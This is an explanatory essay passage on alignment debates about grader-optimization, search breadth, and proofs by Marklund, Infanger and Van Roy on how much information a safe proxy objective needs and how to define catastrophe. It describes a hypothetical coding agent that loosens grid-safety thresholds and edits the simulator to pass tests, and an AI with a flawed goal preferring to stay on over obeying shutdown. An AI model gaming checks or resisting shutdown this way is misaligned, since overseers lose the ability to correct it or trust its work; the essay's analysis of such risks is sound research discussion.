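Turner and Shah also disagreed about what counts as a grader-optimizer. Turner had sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. It starts with an empty plan, generates five modifications at a time and accepts the first that raises the predicted number of diamonds. Shah pointed out that this looks like an actor optimizing the output of a grader. Turner replied that the program scores a plan by the number of diamonds it predicts, and would become a grader-optimizer if it scored a plan by how strongly its own diamond evaluation would respond. The two programs do differ, because only the second gains by corrupting the evaluation. But if the first program compared a billion modifications instead of five, it would also select for errors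 in its predictions. An agent that wants the right thing has no motive to exploit such errors, but it still has to limit or correct its search to avoid exploiting them by accident.

Steven Byrnes made the related objection that an AI pursues diamonds as it understands them, which may differ from how its programmer understands them. The AI may then find a new way to make diamonds that it considers brilliant but the programmer considers a loophole. Turner's description seems to avoid this conflict only because it leaves the programmer out. Byrnes thought Turner's real target was simple graders that never change. After the two talked, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to unclear writing, and in December 2022 he clarified that grader-optimization means optimising mainly or only the grader's output.

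Even an agent with the right concept can make a disastrous mistake. The commenter tailcalled imagined the child who values hard work reading some popular neuroscience, deciding that brain surgery would help with concentration, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen, and claimed only that such an agent will meet fewer of its own errors because it doesn't go looking for them.

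### Can a capable planner do without a wide search?

Another commenter on Turner's essay worried that searching for high-scoring plans might be too useful to give up. In that case, someone would build systems that do it, and researchers would have to make them safe. Wei Dai, a veteran contributor to these debates, argued that an AI that picks the best plan it can find will beat an equally well-resourced rival that does not.

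Turner considered this backwards. An agent that searches every plan must defend its evaluation against plans that would trick it, which takes effort it could spend on useful work if it avoided such plans. Turner argued that people do avoid them, and that they usually consider about three options when planning.

Dai doubted that people are a reassuring example. They fall for scams, join cults and talk themselves into crazy ideologies, although each of them searches very little. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does, and could come upon dangerous ideas at least as often. Turner answered that in most such cases someone else is trying to deceive the victim. Dai replied that many ideologies come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions, and Turner conceded that dangerous thoughts might be more common than the essays had assumed.

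Another suggestion was that practical planners use softmax, which reweights options by e^(λU), instead of always taking the maximum. This helps only while the estimated values are close together. Dai gave the example of an AI with a flawed goal deciding whether to obey a shutdown order. If the AI values staying on far more than shutting down, softmax makes almost the same choice as a maximiser. When λ times the difference in value is 10, the odds in favour of staying on are about 22,000 to 1.

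The dispute over usefulness is about how much search a valuable plan requires. For a familiar task, three options from a knowledgeable planner may be enough. A laboratory that wants a new alignment method probably needs a much wider search, in which an agent would need both good intentions and accurate knowledge of where its judgment fails.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Shah's objection treats an instilled goal as one more imperfect proxy. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that fully optimises such a proxy does much worse than if it had acted without any information, unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true reward. They consider both proxies that developers write by hand and proxies that they learn from comparisons.

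In their model, a designer gives the agent a proxy reward that depends only on outcomes and never changes. The agent learns exactly how the environment responds to each policy and chooses the one with the highest expected proxy reward. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so the code still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but could not list every such trick in advance.

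The model defines catastrophe using two reference points. The "contemporary value" is the best average result from a policy chosen without information about the environment or the reward. The "primordial value" is the best average result from fully optimising a reward that has nothing to do with human preferences. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and does little damage, but a superintelligent robot that optimises an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to do so. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy therefore expect the primordial value to be far lower than the contemporary value, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

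A simple case illustrates the role of information. Suppose each outcome is independently safe with probability s, and that safe outcomes have a reward of 1 and unsafe outcomes a reward of 0. The agent can reach only a fraction a of outcomes, and the designer doesn't know which ones when writing the proxy. We can picture the outcomes as sorted at random into 1/a groups, only one of which is reachable. The agent brings about the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward.

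The designer must therefore put a safe outcome at the top of most groups. If the proxy carries no information, the top outcome in each group is safe with probability s. Raising this probability to v takes at least as many bits per group as the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that does so with probability s. The proxy must then carry at least

(1/a)·[ v·log₂(v/s) + (1 − v)·log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s)) ]

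bits of information about the true reward. The general theorem has the same form, with the probability of reaching the most attainable outcome in place of a.

| Outcomes that are safe | Outcomes the agent can reach | Bits needed for an even chance of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | All | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | All | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 million |

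Each comparison's label supplies at most one bit of information, so the 300,000 comparisons in the last row could raise the chance of a safe outcome to at most about 2.3%. If uninformed policies are safe 90% of the time, the designer would do far better to leave the agent untrained.

In the same paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy give a more hopeful result that they call Goldilocks' Law, which reflects the familiar benefit of light selection. They limit the agent with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the best uninformed policies. If some of those policies are really better than others, then for any positive amount of information, some combination of proxy and penalty strength gives better results than the contemporary value.

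But the theorem guarantees very little in practice. If the true reward takes finitely many bits to describe, a proxy that has a one in a thousand chance of being the true reward, and is constant otherwise, satisfies the theorem's conditions. Under the penalty, the constant proxy leaves the agent at the contemporary value and the perfect one improves on it, so the average is slightly above the contemporary value. The theorem doesn't show that an ordinary proxy brings a worthwhile gain, or how strong the penalty should be.

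### Which assumptions carry the conclusion

The most important assumption is that rewards are independent across outcomes, so that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Real preferences have far more structure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a counterexample in a toy world, a grid of 48 by 48 squares where the reward depends only on the distance to one square the designer likes and another the designer dislikes. Naming both squares takes about 22 bits, and an agent with those bits has the true reward exactly, so it does no harm however hard it optimises. The information bound doesn't apply here because neighbouring squares have similar rewards.

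The earlier paper does consider generalisation. It sorts outcomes into cells and gives each cell a single reward, independent of the rewards of other cells. The bound then depends on how often the agent can reach a given cell. The paper argues that this hardly helps, but it assumes that the outcomes in a cell are either all reachable or all unreachable. If each outcome were instead independently reachable with a probability of one in a million, there would be a 99.995% chance that the agent could reach at least one outcome in a cell of ten million, and the factor of a million in the bound would disappear. A broad category such as "the grid keeps running and nobody is hurt" contains a vast number of outcomes, so a capable agent can probably reach some of them in almost any environment.

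The estimate of how much information a real objective needs is also doubtful. For the coding agent, the paper suggests that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound is on the bits needed to find any safe outcome, not a particular one. If one outcome in a million is safe, that takes about 20 bits. It would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare. They may be that rare among all possible data logs, since nearly all of those are noise. A short rule can exclude the noise, but the independence assumption doesn't allow for short rules.

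Another condition is that the set of results the agent can bring about is unrelated to human preferences. This is reasonable for an agent that nothing can stop. It is less reasonable for a weaker agent, because people have deliberately put many bad outcomes out of reach with locks, laws and safety equipment.

The model's restriction to outcomes matters most for rated plans. An overseer who reads a plan can reject any plan that edits the safety simulator, without predicting its consequences. A rule that rewarded the agent for submitting no code would also secure the value of doing nothing, and would need almost no information about preferences. The model excludes both kinds of rule, and even breaks ties between policies by their outcomes. But an overseer who judges plans by their actions gives up some of the benefit of an advanced AI, which can find methods that people would not have recognised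 as good.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the designer never revises the proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy suggest letting the designer correct the agent as it acts, and letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from the environment what the designer wants. In the simple case, a designer who knew which group was reachable would need only nine bits instead of nine million. The theorem is a strong warning about an unstoppable agent with a permanent objective that does not generalise, but much weaker evidence about a goal that generalises roughly as human preferences do, or about an overseer who can still change the rating.

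### Measuring a catastrophe

In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues replace the earlier definition of catastrophe with one that doesn't involve an agent pursuing an unrelated goal. They argue that the old definition relied on facts about the environment that are hard to establish, because it depended on what such an agent would actually achieve.

It keeps two reference points. The baseline value, B, is the expected result if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, O, is the expected result of a course of events that is independent of human preferences and has the shortest possible description as a computer program. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

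V ≤ η·O + (1 − η)·B.

When η is 0, this includes any result no better than leaving the agent switched off. When η is 1, the agent has undone everything that made the baseline better than a world indifferent to people. A robot that knocks over a vase makes the result worse than the baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of the gap between the baseline and that indifferent world.

In the grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the baseline comes from the good state people have already put the world in, and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. The measure counts lost progress as well as destruction, so an agent that did no damage but froze everything in place would score 4.1, which is 0.47-catastrophic.

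Marklund and colleagues use the computer game Minecraft to argue that the orthogonal value is low enough to deserve the name. In their version, the world is a grid of a billion cells, each holding one of 440 kinds of block, and a player has spent a long time building a city in it. A program of about a dozen symbols could replace the city by filling the grid at random, but almost none of the resulting worlds would contain a beautiful park or a useful building. These worlds would still be much better than the worst possible one, which might be a city of giant spiders for a designer with a phobia. This matches the usual concern that a misaligned AI would destroy what people value as a side effect, without wishing to hurt them.

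The definition depends on the choice of programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological, but their argument that ordinary languages behave well is informal. They also do not prove a new version of the information bound. In the simple case with safe and unsafe outcomes, changing the definition makes little difference, because any outcome chosen without regard to preferences is safe with the same probability s. The bound's weaknesses come from its assumptions about rewards and reachability, which a better definition of catastrophe does not change.

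The definition does help separate degrees of failure when selecting plans. In the example with one deceptive plan in a hundred, suppose carrying out no plan is worth 0 and losing everything people had built is worth −30. A search through ten plans is already past the point where average quality peaks, but its result is still far better than no plan. Unlimited selection, where average quality approaches −3, is 0.1-catastrophic.
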